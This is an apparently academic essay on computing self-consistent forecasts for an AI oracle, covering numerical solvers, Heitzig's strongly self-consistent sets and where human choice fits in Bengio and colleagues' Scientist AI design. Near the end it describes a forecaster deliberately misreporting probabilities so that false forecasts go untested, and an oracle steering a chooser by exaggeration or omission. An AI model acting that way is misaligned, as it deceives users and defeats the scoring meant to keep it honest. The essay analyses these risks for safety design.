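A subdivision program discards every box that it can prove empty and splits the others. It can also apply a version of Newton's method to a whole box, and if the result fits strictly inside that box, the box contains exactly one solution. For the founder, the interval from 0.79 to 0.81 shrinks to the interval from 0.7984 to 0.8016, so it contains exactly one solution. Some small boxes remain that the program can neither discard nor confirm. These suspect boxes are unavoidable where a curve touches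 the diagonal without crossing it.

If the arithmetic is sound, every solution lies in some box the program returns. But in the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *An efficient algorithm for global interval solution of nonlinear algebraic equations* (2018) halves each surviving box along every unknown at once, which splits it into 1,024 smaller boxes for ten unknowns and more than a million for twenty.

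Discarding boxes early can keep the amount of computation well below this. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*, collected 581 systems of equations from earlier research and ran each program on each system with a limit of 1,000 seconds. A subdivision program called IbexSolve finished 459 systems, and in 393 cases it left no suspect boxes. The table compares it with an exact algebraic method in Maple on the 451 systems made only of polynomials. A forecast for n outcomes has n − 1 unknowns, because the last probability follows from the others.

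| Unknowns | Systems | Finished by IbexSolve | Finished by Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| 4–6 | 104 | 86 | 93 |
| 7–10 | 100 | 87 | 70 |
| 11–25 | 76 | 55 | 18 |
| 26–50 | 41 | 24 | 4 |
| 51–100 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Over 100 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

These results are encouraging for an oracle that forecasts up to about ten outcomes, but the equations for real audiences may be harder to solve than the published ones.

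An oracle should always report the suspect boxes. In 31 of the polynomial systems, Maple found more solutions than IbexSolve had confirmed, and every extra solution was inside a suspect box. Most of the difficulty in confirming solutions seems to come from those that have merged, as the founder's two upper solutions do when her curve is just low enough for them to meet.

Rounding errors can also break the guarantee. Xu and colleagues compared the two programs on thousands of versions of a model of coupled oscillators. In four versions, IbexSolve found one solution fewer than Maple and reported no suspect box that might contain the missing one. The missing solutions reappeared when the researchers switched off a step that uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. In a robot-arm problem, IbexSolve confirmed 64 solutions for one way of writing the equations and none for an equivalent way. Splitting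 the initial box in two by hand restored them. IbexSolve can also count a solution twice if the solution lies near the boundary between two boxes, but this is easy to correct afterwards.

Subdivision works less well when the solutions form a continuum. According to *Branch-and-Prune Search Strategies for Numerical Constraint Solving*, a straightforward search is then often inefficient and often can't prove that everything in a returned box is a solution. In the factory example, where every split between towns A and B is self-consistent, the program would return a chain of suspect boxes along one edge of the simplex, about a million of them if each were a millionth wide.

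### Continuation from an easier problem

If f is a polynomial, the oracle can start from equations whose solutions it already knows and gradually change them into the ones it wants to solve. For the founder, whose displacement D(p) is a polynomial of degree four, it could use

H(p, t) = tγ(p⁴ − 1) + (1 − t)D(p),

where γ is a random complex number. When t is 1, the solutions of H = 0 are 1, −1, i and −i. The oracle lowers t to 0 in small steps and follows each solution as it moves. The four paths end at 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and −1/3, and the oracle discards the last because it isn't a probability.

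The paths have to run through complex numbers because real solutions can merge and disappear along the way. Complex solutions can also show a near miss. If the founder's curve is too low by 0.005, two paths end near 0.853 ± 0.014i. These aren't forecasts, but the oracle can tell from their small imaginary parts that the curve almost meets the diagonal there.

Bates, Breiding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* why this method finds every isolated solution. Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions to the product of the equations' degrees, and one can always construct a starting system with that many known solutions. The random constants for which the method fails have measure zero, so with probability one the paths stay smooth until the end and reach all the isolated solutions.

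The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of paths. Each extra outcome doubles that number if the equations have degree two and quadruples it if they have degree four. Many paths can be useless. *Homotopy Iterators* (2025) describes paths that run off to infinity, meet each other or end at solutions that aren't isolated. In the example with three technical standards, the two equations have degree three, so there are nine paths. Seven lead to the seven self-consistent forecasts and two run off to infinity. With ten standards there would be 19,683 paths for 1,023 solutions. However, a computer can follow each path separately, so Bates and colleagues consider the method well suited to using many processors at once.

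Using the structure of the equations can reduce the number of paths. In a game with three players and two options each, the product of the degrees is eight, but *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) gives a bound of two for typical games if every player uses both options with positive probability. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* argues that continuation suits games particularly well because we know how to build and solve a starting system for them.

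The guarantee applies to the exact paths, but a program follows them only approximately. Xu and colleagues warn that it can jump from one path to another and miss a solution. Sometimes a check afterwards can rule this out. *Experiments on the zeros of harmonic polynomials using certified counting* (2014) studies equations that have exactly n² complex solutions. If all n² paths end at different points, and a separate calculation confirms that each point is close to a true solution, the list is complete. An oracle could use the same check whenever the exact number of complex solutions is known in advance.

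### Response maps made of linear pieces

An oracle may well estimate f with a neural network, which usually isn't a polynomial. One common kind uses units that output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle. If the network has one layer of these units, each unit switches on along a straight line across the triangle, so 128 units cut it into at most 8,257 pieces. The estimate of f is linear within each piece, so the oracle can solve the equations for a self-consistent forecast there and keep the solution if it lies in that piece.

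*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this idea to find every fixed point of networks fitted to brain recordings. The amount of computation is fixed in advance, and the list is guaranteed to be complete for the fitted network, though the network may still describe the audience incorrectly. For an oracle's network of this kind, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of outcomes.

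| Outcomes | Forecasts in whole percentages | Continuation paths, degree two | Continuation paths, degree four | Largest number of pieces, 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,151 | 4 | 16 | 8,257 |
| 6 | about 97 million | 32 | 1,024 | about 276 million |
| 10 | about 4.3 trillion | 512 | 262,144 | about 21 trillion |

For ten outcomes, continuation has by far the smallest numbers in the table, but following one path takes much more work than testing one forecast. Continuation also works only when the equations are polynomial.

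### Deflation

Deflation changes the equations each time the search finds a solution, so that the search won't return to it. The simplest version divides the displacement by the distance from the known solution. Both shrink near that solution, so the result no longer approaches zero there, but it is still zero at every other solution.

Suppose an oracle applies Newton's method to the founder's displacement, starting at 0.5. The method follows the slope of the curve to estimate where the curve reaches zero, and it ends at 0.9. The oracle then divides the displacement by the distance from 0.9 and starts again from 0.5. This search ends at −1/3, which the oracle can't use as a forecast but still divides out. The next two searches end at 0.8 and 0.1. The oracle has now found every solution from the same starting point, including the one that repeated updating can't find. The method works unusually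 well here because each division leaves a simpler polynomial.

Deflation is not guaranteed in general to find every solution. *Deflation Techniques for Stellarator Equilibrium and Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to devices that confine hot plasma, notes that a search may fail to reach a new solution after deflation. Farrell, Birkisson and Funke (2014), in *Deflation techniques for finding distinct solutions of nonlinear partial differential equations*, show that the results can depend heavily on the settings. In one geometry problem, they found between one and seven solutions from the same starting point, depending on a single parameter, and they couldn't tell in advance which value would work best. Using the negatives of known solutions as new starting points raised the total to nine, and they knew that others existed. In a problem about alloys, they found all three known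 solutions with three of their six settings. With the other three they found only two, and one of those runs also returned a false third solution.

The computation deflation requires needn't grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. For an equation with about 100 unknowns, deflation found both solutions in roughly one second on a laptop, while a method based on polynomial continuation had taken 5 hours and 39 minutes on 96 processor cores. Farrell and colleagues also applied deflation to problems with up to about two billion unknowns.

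In one of their examples, a fluid enters a channel that suddenly widens. One possible flow is symmetric and the others come in mirror-image pairs, so the total number of solutions must be odd. The program found six, which meant that at least one was missing. They found the seventh by starting new searches from the mirror images of the known solutions, and then had the program do this automatically whenever it found an even number.

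### Many random starts

The oracle can also run Newton's method or another search from many random forecasts and collect the distinct results. Each search may take little computation, even with many outcomes, but running more searches can never prove that the list is complete. If a share s of the starting points lead to a solution, the chance that N random starts all miss it is (1 − s)ᴺ. About 300 starts give a 95% chance of finding a solution reached from 1% of starting points, but a solution reached from one in a million would need about three million starts for the same chance. Finding every solution also takes more starts when there are many of them. For ten technical standards, finding all 1,023 solutions would take about 7,700 starts on average, even if every start led to a solution and all solutions were equally likely.

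The number of solutions found only once gives an estimate of how often further starts would find new ones. If 1,000 starts find five such solutions, roughly 0.5% of further starts will probably lead to new ones. This doesn't show how many solutions remain, since thousands of them could share that 0.5%. Theory can sometimes supply an expected total. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2022) derives the average number of fixed points for networks with random connections, but the number for one particular response map may be far from that average.

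The search may keep missing the same solutions even after further starts stop producing new ones. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* compares its complete method with random restarts on a 128-unit network that has 17 fixed points. The restarts did not find all 17, probably because many starting points led the search to the same few pieces of the map. Choosing starts only from pieces that can occur gave better results in some cases.

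## What changes when the whole set is announced

If the oracle publishes all three of the founder's self-consistent forecasts together, she and her investors will react to the whole list, and her real chance may match none of the numbers on it.

### How the founder reacts to a list

To work out what happens, we need a response map for sets, where f(C) is the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. Heitzig extends the founder example in this way. In his toy model, the founder notices only the lowest and highest numbers in the set. She reacts to the midpoint m as she would to a single forecast of m, but the ambiguity unsettles her and pulls her chance towards 0.4. The pull grows with the width w of the range:

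f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Heitzig treats a refusal to answer as announcing the empty set, ∅, and sets f(∅) at 0.4.

The list of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of 0.8. A forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.417, so the founder's chance is 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41. That is more than 0.3 away from every number on the list.

| Announcement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
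| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Anything from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.41 |

Publishing all three forecasts therefore leaves her about where she would have been if the oracle had refused to answer.

Some evidence suggests that people treat a range differently from a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a problem by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think blue is less likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. They seem to avoid bets with unknown odds, although some experiments have found this pattern less often than researchers expected. The experiments don't show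 how much a published range would change a founder's chances, so the 0.41 depends on Heitzig's formula.

### Requiring the result to be in the set

Since readers will react to a set, the oracle could look for one that stays true after they react. Heitzig proposes that it answer with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* that refusing to give a single probability can reflect a clear judgement that any one number would be arbitrary given the evidence. The founder's oracle, by contrast, may know exactly what each announcement would lead to and still have no grounds for choosing one.

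We could at least ask that a set C contain the chance it brings about, so that f(C) is in C. The founder's list fails this test because her chance is 0.409, which isn't on the list. The oracle could fix that by adding 0.409. The lowest and highest numbers would stay the same, so her chance would still be 0.409, and now on the list.

Heitzig argues that this requirement is too weak. A founder who reads the longer list may narrow it down herself, and the answer includes no instruction against this. If everyone settles on 0.409 and acts as though the oracle had announced only that, her chance falls to 0.317, which isn't on the list. The requirement also allows the answer "anything from 0 to 1", which can never be wrong.

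The requirement also doesn't lead to a single answer, even if we ask for the smallest set that meets it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it, and they have no number in common, so no smallest set lies inside both. The oracle would have to pick one, and Heitzig wants to take that decision away from it.

### Strong self-consistency

Readers of a set C can keep all of it or narrow it to any smaller set C′ inside it. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that these readings bring about:

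C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C is then exactly the set of chances that readers can bring about by narrowing the answer. The empty set counts as one of the smaller sets, so C always contains f(∅), the chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. We can call this chance the baseline.

A set can be strongly self-consistent even when no single forecast is. Under the distancing law, for example, any forecast of at least 0.5 prevents the outbreak. Suppose the government looks at the highest number in the set, and does nothing if it hears no forecast. The set containing 0 and 1 is then strongly self-consistent:

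| Reading | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 |

The answer is true, but it doesn't tell the government that distancing is what makes the difference. A conditional forecast would.

### Why there is a smallest solution

Finding a strongly self-consistent set is another fixed-point problem, with sets in place of numbers. Let F be the operator that takes each set C to all the chances that its readings bring about:

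F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent exactly when F(C) = C. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set allows all the old readings and some new ones. F is therefore increasing for every audience, even one that does the opposite of what it hears.

In 1927 Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that every increasing operator on the subsets of a set has a fixed point. In *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, Tarski (1955) extended this to all complete lattices and showed that there is always a smallest and a largest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets of forecasts, "smaller" means "contained in", and the greatest lower bound of a group of sets is their overlap.

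The proof for the smallest fixed point is short.

1. Call a set C closed under readings if F(C) lies inside C. The set of all forecasts from 0 to 1 has this property. Let S be the overlap of all the sets that have it.
2. S lies inside each such C. Since F is increasing, F(S) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. So F(S) lies inside all of these sets, and therefore inside S.
3. Apply F again. Since F(S) lies inside S, F(F(S)) lies inside F(S), so F(S) is also closed under readings. S lies inside every such set, so it lies inside F(S).
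4. S and F(S) each lie inside the other, so they are equal. Every other fixed point is closed under readings and therefore contains S.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this theorem doesn't need continuity, and it gives the oracle a definite answer to report. Heitzig proposes that the oracle always report the smallest solution. If announcements have no effect on the outcome, that solution is a single number, the ordinary forecast. The rule has no bias towards high or low probabilities, since asking about failure instead of success would give the same answer with each probability p replaced by 1 − p.

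### Building the founder's answer

The oracle can build the smallest solution by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly.

| Times F has acted | Founder's set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.308, 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.227, 0.273, 0.308, 0.400 |
| 4 | 11 numbers from 0.170 to 0.400 |

In the third row, 0.227 results if everyone hears 0.308, and 0.273 results if everyone hears both 0.308 and 0.400. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, so the rows could in general contain up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 numbers. The founder's sets grow more slowly because she reacts only to the lowest and highest numbers in a set.

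The numbers approach 0.1, but none of these sets contains it. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which include their limits. If similar sets always have similar effects, all the numbers produced this way, together with their limits, form the smallest closed solution. Otherwise the oracle may have to add the limits and apply F again. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) describes the general procedure, which can continue even after infinitely many steps.

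For the founder, Heitzig's computation gives every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. These include the bad forecast, 0.1, but neither of the good ones, 0.8 and 0.9. The process starts at 0.4, and any set of numbers between 0.1 and 0.4 leads to a chance in the same range, so it can never reach 0.8 or 0.9. If the oracle announced this answer, the founder's chance would be about 0.22, compared with 0.40 if it had refused to answer.

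### Including every self-consistent forecast

Heitzig also gives an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. To find it, the oracle starts with those numbers instead of the empty set. Applying F never removes any of them, because refusing to answer produces the baseline and announcing a self-consistent forecast alone produces that forecast. Tarski's argument then shows that a smallest solution exists among the sets that contain them all.

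For the founder, this is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing that interval leads to a chance of 0.41, which is inside it. The interval also includes numbers that aren't self-consistent, such as 0.5. Each belongs there because people could read the announcement in a way that makes it the actual chance, though usually not by all settling on that number.

In the founder's case, the oracle can find the even-handed answer without the complete list that this variant seems to require, which is hard to obtain. It starts with all forecasts from 0 to 1 and applies F repeatedly. The ends of the range follow the two sequences of corrections from 0 and 1 described earlier, so the range shrinks to 0.10–0.90. This procedure finds the largest strongly self-consistent set, which must contain every self-consistent forecast. For other audiences, that set may be wider than the even-handed answer.

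### When the answer is an interval

For a single event, Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals as answers, with F giving the smallest interval that contains the baseline and all the other results. In whole percentages, this reduces the number of possible answers from about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets of forecasts to 5,151 intervals, counting single numbers as intervals.

He then proves a simple formula under two conditions:

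- Announcing a range from s to t leads to a chance between f(s) and f(t).
- The response to single forecasts is continuous, and a higher forecast never leads to a lower chance.

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the forecast reached by repeatedly correcting it. Each application of F extends the interval by one correction.

The founder's response breaks the first condition. Announcing 0.95 leads to 0.933 and announcing 1 leads to 0.95, but announcing "0.95 to 1" leads to 0.927, because the ambiguity lowers her chance. The formula still gives the right interval for her, 0.1 to 0.4, because the condition fails only for ranges that this answer doesn't involve.

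The interval needn't end at the stable forecast nearest the baseline. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest one would be 0.9, but repeated correction would lead down to 0.1. An answer of "0.6 to 0.9" wouldn't be strongly self-consistent, since readers who settled on 0.6 would make the chance 0.54.

On the ring road, the second condition fails because a higher forecast makes a jam less likely. Suppose that drivers react to the midpoint of a range, and that the road jams with probability 0.8 if they hear nothing. Announcing 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.32, and announcing any range between those two numbers leads to a probability between them. The smallest self-consistent interval is therefore 0.32 to 0.8. The city would announce "between 32% and 80%", although a forecast of 50% would be exactly right.

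### A computation that always stops

When there are several outcomes, Heitzig uses convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. If the response is linear and readers react to the centre of the set, the smallest answer consists of the baseline, its successive corrections, all mixtures of these and any limits. In the three-road example, suppose the baseline is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each correction shifts every probability to the next road, so the third correction restores the baseline. The answer is a triangle around the one correct forecast, which gives each road a probability of one third.

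For other linear responses, the corrections approach the solution from one side. The answer can then have infinitely many corners, so an oracle can't list them all.

Heitzig avoids this by allowing only a finite family of shapes. Let d be the number of values in a forecast, each between 0 and 1, and let k be a whole number that sets the precision. The permitted shapes have flat sides, with directions given by whole numbers from −k to k and positions given by multiples of 1/k. After each application of F, the oracle rounds the result to the smallest permitted shape that contains it. The rounding never adds a point more than 3d/k away from the original set.

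The procedure must stop because every step that changes the shape pushes at least one side outward to its next permitted position. The number of steps is at most

((2k + 1)ᵈ − 1) × 2dk² + 1.

For one event and k = 100, the error bound is 0.03 and the limit is 4,000,001 steps. The founder's case would need far fewer, since ten corrections bring 0.4 to within 0.001 of 0.1. For two values, the same error bound requires k = 200, and the limit rises to about 25.7 billion steps. Each step can also take a lot of computation, because the oracle has to check all the ways of narrowing the current set.

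The computed answer always contains the exact one and is strongly self-consistent to within 3d/k, but it can be much wider. If the baseline were just below an unstable forecast, rounding could push the top of the range past that forecast, and the range would then grow to the next stable one.

### Compared with a list for a person to choose from

The main advantage of Heitzig's rule is that it leaves the oracle nothing to choose. Heitzig proposes it to replace the audited selection step in Bengio and colleagues' design. The rule would also remove the need for a person to choose.

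However, the answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the founder's chance after a refusal were 0.79, the smallest interval would be 0.1 to 0.79. If it were 0.81, the interval would be 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle that could shift its estimate of the baseline by two percentage points could turn a mostly discouraging answer into an encouraging one, even though it had no choice about what to report afterwards. The baseline is also hard to define, because investors might take a refusal as bad news, so a refusal isn't the same as the founder never having asked. Heitzig leaves open whether relying on the baseline in this way is harmless.

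The designers must also choose between the two variants. The smallest answer would give the founder a chance of about 0.22, and the even-handed one about 0.41. People can make this choice once, in advance and in public, which is safer than letting the oracle decide case by case, but the choice still affects what happens to the founder.

The smallest answer can leave out options. In the earlier case where investors make any forecast from 0.2 to 0.7 come true, a baseline of 0.4 would stop the process at once. The oracle would report only 0.4, and the founder would not learn that 0.7 was also possible. The even-handed answer would include the whole range, but only if the estimated response map was accurate. In the original founder example, an estimate too low by 0.005 would shrink the even-handed interval from 0.10–0.90 to about 0.09–0.40.

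Readers' responses are harder to estimate for sets than for single forecasts. Even if readers react only to the two ends of a range, there are 5,151 possible announcements in whole percentages instead of 101, and each startup still provides one outcome for one announcement. In one version of his proposal, Heitzig sketches a neural network that privately predicts the outcome of each hypothetical range. It would learn from the outcomes of the ranges the oracle actually announced. Its predictions are ordinary probabilities, so one can score them in the usual way, which is difficult with sets. But Bengio and colleagues allow the outcomes of announced ranges only in the dataset for a later training run, so the sketch would need changing to fit their design.

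Strong self-consistency also assumes that everyone narrows the answer in the same way. If the founder reads "0.10 to 0.90" and settles on 0.9 while her investors settle on 0.1, f doesn't give her chance, because f describes only what happens when they all react to the same set. Her chance could then fall outside the interval.

A founder who receives a range still has to decide what to do. Suppose she could take a job that she values as much as a 0.5 chance of success. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with only a set of probabilities and shows that they can lead to different choices. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, comparing worst cases favours the job, and comparing best cases favours the startup. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains another rule, maximality, under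 which she should prefer one option only if it is better for every probability in the set, so here she may choose either.

These rules usually treat the probability as unknown but unaffected by the forecast, whereas the founder's chance depends on which forecast people hear. If she wants a 0.9 chance, the oracle has to announce 0.9 alone. She could learn from a list of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 that 0.9 would be correct if announced, provided her investors hadn't seen the list. The interval from 0.10 to 0.90 wouldn't let her distinguish 0.9 from 0.5, which would be false if announced.

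## Presenting the choice to a person

The founder's list is useful to her only while her investors haven't read it. In the simplest arrangement, the oracle shows the list privately to one person, the chooser, who picks an entry. The oracle then announces only that number. The response map describes exactly this kind of announcement, so the chosen forecast should come true.

### Who may see the list

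The most obvious risk is a leak. If everyone sees 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 together, the founder's chance falls to about 0.41 in Heitzig's toy model. Suppose instead that only some people see the list, and that a share s of her prospects depends on them. They react to the list and everyone else reacts to the announced forecast p, so her chance is

(1 − s)f(p) + 0.41s.

If s is 0.1, announcing 0.9 gives her a chance of 0.85. If s is 0.01, it gives her 0.895, so a small leak barely matters after the forecast is announced. It matters more if the oracle accounts for the leak and lists only exact solutions. Once s is slightly above 0.01, the curve no longer reaches the diagonal near 0.8 or 0.9, so both good forecasts drop off the list, though allowing a tolerance would keep them.

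Even if the list is kept secret, an investor with an equally good oracle could compute it and would then know that 0.9 was one of three possible announcements.

Letting the founder choose is a problem because she is part of the forecast's audience. How hard she works depends on what she hears, and to choose 0.9 she must also have read 0.1. The effect might be small, since Heitzig's formula describes people who are left with an unresolved range, whereas she has picked one forecast and knows that her investors are about to read 0.9. But nobody has measured how people react to a forecast they picked themselves. It is safer for her to tell somebody else what she wants, such as the best chance of success without giving up control of the company, and let that person read the list and choose. The delegate must have no stake in the startup and must not hint at what else was on the list.

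Investors may also know that somebody chose the number, even if they never see the alternatives. Some will suspect the founder picked a flattering forecast and will ignore it. If they act as though the oracle had given no forecast, the arithmetic is almost the same as for a leak, because the founder's chance is 0.4 when the oracle gives none.

It is better to estimate a response map for the announcement investors will actually hear, which is "0.9, chosen from the forecasts that would come true", because keeping the whole procedure secret would be fragile. That map's solutions may differ from the original's, but they will remain true even though investors know about the choice. Only the contents of the list then have to stay private. Past choices are poor evidence about this map, though, because founders who pick 0.9 may differ from those who pick 0.8.

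### What each entry should show

The founder needs more than a list of three numbers to choose from. The table gives the founder's options, including silence, assuming the estimated response map may be wrong by up to 0.005 at any point.

| | No answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Estimated displacement | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Range for the real chance | not estimated | 0.095–0.105 | 0.795–0.805 | 0.895–0.905 |
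| If somebody keeps revising the forecast | – | Returns to 0.1 | Moves to 0.1 or 0.9 | Returns to 0.9 |
| Movement of the solution per unit of error | – | 2.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| If the true curve is 0.005 lower | – | Solution moves to 0.09 | No solution nearby | No solution nearby |

The last row changes how the chooser should read the row on revision. If the true curve is 0.005 lower than the estimate, an oracle that started at 0.9 and kept updating would eventually lower the founder's forecast to 0.09. A chooser who relies on 0.9 should therefore also arrange for the oracle to announce it once and not update it.

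Below the table, the oracle should state which forecasts its search couldn't rule out. Here it would state, "If the displacement's slope never exceeds 0.85 and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.005, every self-consistent forecast lies between 0.090 and 0.110 or between 0.774 and 0.920." The chooser can then ask where the 0.85 and the 0.005 came from.

Anyone who cares only about success will pick 0.9 from this table. The choice is harder when other consequences matter. Announcing 0.9 might bring in more money than 0.8 but leave investors owning more of the company, or it might persuade employees to invest savings that they would lose if the startup failed anyway. The oracle can estimate each of these consequences by predicting what would happen if it announced a given number. These extra predictions don't have to be self-consistent, because the oracle never publishes them. If the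 chooser passed them on, other people would read them, and they would have effects of their own.

### Selection in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues have worked out in most detail where such a choice would fit in an AI system. In their design, a forecast q satisfies the "performative prediction consistency constraint" if

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where Q is the trained Predictor, y is the event and x is the context. This is the familiar condition f(q) = q, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true response map. They note that several values of q may satisfy it, or none.

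The Predictor answers only questions of the form "how likely is y if the system announces q?" Each has a single answer, so the Predictor doesn't choose among the self-consistent forecasts. A separate program, the Scaffold, calls the Predictor, looks for values that satisfy the constraint and decides what to release. If no value satisfies it, the Scaffold can release a forecast whose displacement is close to the smallest possible. The split is meant to keep every decision about consequences in code that people can inspect.

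Under Requirement 5.19 of the paper, explicit, audited criteria must govern each of the Scaffold's decisions, including how it breaks ties between self-consistent forecasts. The paper lists several acceptable kinds of criteria, which give very different results for the founder.

| Criterion | Result for the founder |
|---|---|
| Training objective, calibration on past data, fixed test suites | No preference, if they assess only the Predictor behind all three forecasts |
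| Smallest displacement | 0.8, after rounding to eight binary digits |
| Lowest predicted probability of a specified harm | 0.9 if the harm is failure |

The second result is an artifact of rounding. None of the three forecasts has a finite binary form, so the Scaffold would have to round them. The displacement after rounding is smallest at 0.8, partly because the curve is closest to parallel with the diagonal there and partly because 0.8 happens to be nearest to a permitted value. The rule is explicit and auditable, but it would pick the founder's future for a reason unrelated to her.

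The harm criterion gives a relevant reason for choosing one forecast over another, but someone has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to people, and say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They believe their design can work with an imperfect definition.

Their Guardrail uses a Predictor to compare the probability of harm, p, if a forecast is released with the probability if it is withheld. It blocks the release if releasing would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. If the harm is the startup's failure, silence leaves a 0.6 chance of it, or 0.41 in log-odds. Announcing a 0.1 chance of success raises the chance of failure to 0.9, or 2.20 in log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the Guardrail would block that forecast but allow 0.8 and 0.9, which both make failure less likely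 than silence does. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, and the paper says that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. The founder's case may be one of them, since silence gives her a 0.4 chance of success, half what she would have if 0.8 were announced.

"Audited human judgement" is Heitzig's own phrase for this selection step. Bengio and colleagues state their requirement in terms of criteria and don't mention a person reading a list and deciding case by case. Their requirement doesn't rule this out, because they present it as sufficient for their analysis and leave open what is necessary. A written rule could name who chooses for each kind of question and require a record of what that person saw and picked. But the safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only harm that originates in the Predictor. It excludes harm by people who deliberately misuse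 honest predictions, so it offers no protection against a bad chooser.

### How the list can steer the chooser

Whoever prepares a list can influence what people pick from it. The oracle can easily limit some of this influence by always listing forecasts from lowest to highest, describing each one under the same headings and never marking one as recommended.

Omissions are harder to prevent. A search that starts from the founder's baseline of 0.4 and repeatedly corrects the forecast finds only 0.1, so whoever sets the starting point can remove both good forecasts without saying anything false. Publishing the search method helps, as does having an independent team repeat the search on the same estimate of f. The statement about exclusions also helps, because anyone who searched carelessly would have to admit that they hadn't ruled out the range around 0.8 and 0.9.

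None of this exposes an error in the estimate, such as the error of 0.005 that removes both good forecasts from a list of exact solutions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would be rare because serious harm would take very large errors or many errors that fit together, and training never rewards such a pattern. Here a single small error would be enough, so their argument gives the founder little protection and she depends more on the tolerance.

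If there are a thousand self-consistent forecasts, or a continuum, somebody has to summarise them, and the summary can hide the option the chooser would have wanted. The chooser could instead state a goal, such as the highest expected number of jobs, and ask for the forecast that best meets it and a few very different ones that meet it almost as well. Computing these forecasts is practical for linear response maps but can be intractable in general.

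The same system produces the list and predicts the consequences, and the chooser can check those predictions only for the forecast that the oracle announces. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from work by Othman and Sandholm, of how a forecaster could exploit this. One action gives a 0.5 chance of success and another gives 0.25, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances accurately, the user takes the better action and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, the user takes the other one, so the false forecast is never tested. The other action's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls to 0.19.

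An oracle with the same incentive would want the founder to avoid 0.8, which has the worst expected penalty of her three forecasts. It could do this by exaggerating the drawbacks of 0.8. Boeken and colleagues show how to remove the incentive by scoring only the displacement. Suppose n similar startups hear the forecast p and a share r of them succeed. The penalty is then

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

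The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so on average the penalty equals the squared displacement. All three of the founder's forecasts have an expected penalty of zero, so the oracle gains nothing by steering her from one to another. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each forecast, and it still doesn't test the oracle's claims about the entries nobody chose.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, training never scores the Predictor on what its announcements cause, so this incentive shouldn't arise. But they concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it actually believes. Their Predictor has to support its answers with statements in ordinary language, and the probabilities of those statements must be consistent with one another. This check could still miss beliefs that the Predictor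 can't put into words.

### Choosing a forecast is taking an action

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn against asking an oracle questions where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because its answer would then determine the outcome more than describe it. This is still true when a person chooses from a list of self-consistent forecasts, but that person becomes responsible for the outcome and can be selfish or mistaken.

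The founder's investors have some protection because the forecast is true. An investor who hears 0.9 and pays a fair price for a 0.9 chance hasn't been misled about the odds. But the founder still picked the number for its effect on them, and some people would have been better off with a different forecast, such as a rival who might have hired her engineers after a forecast of 0.1.

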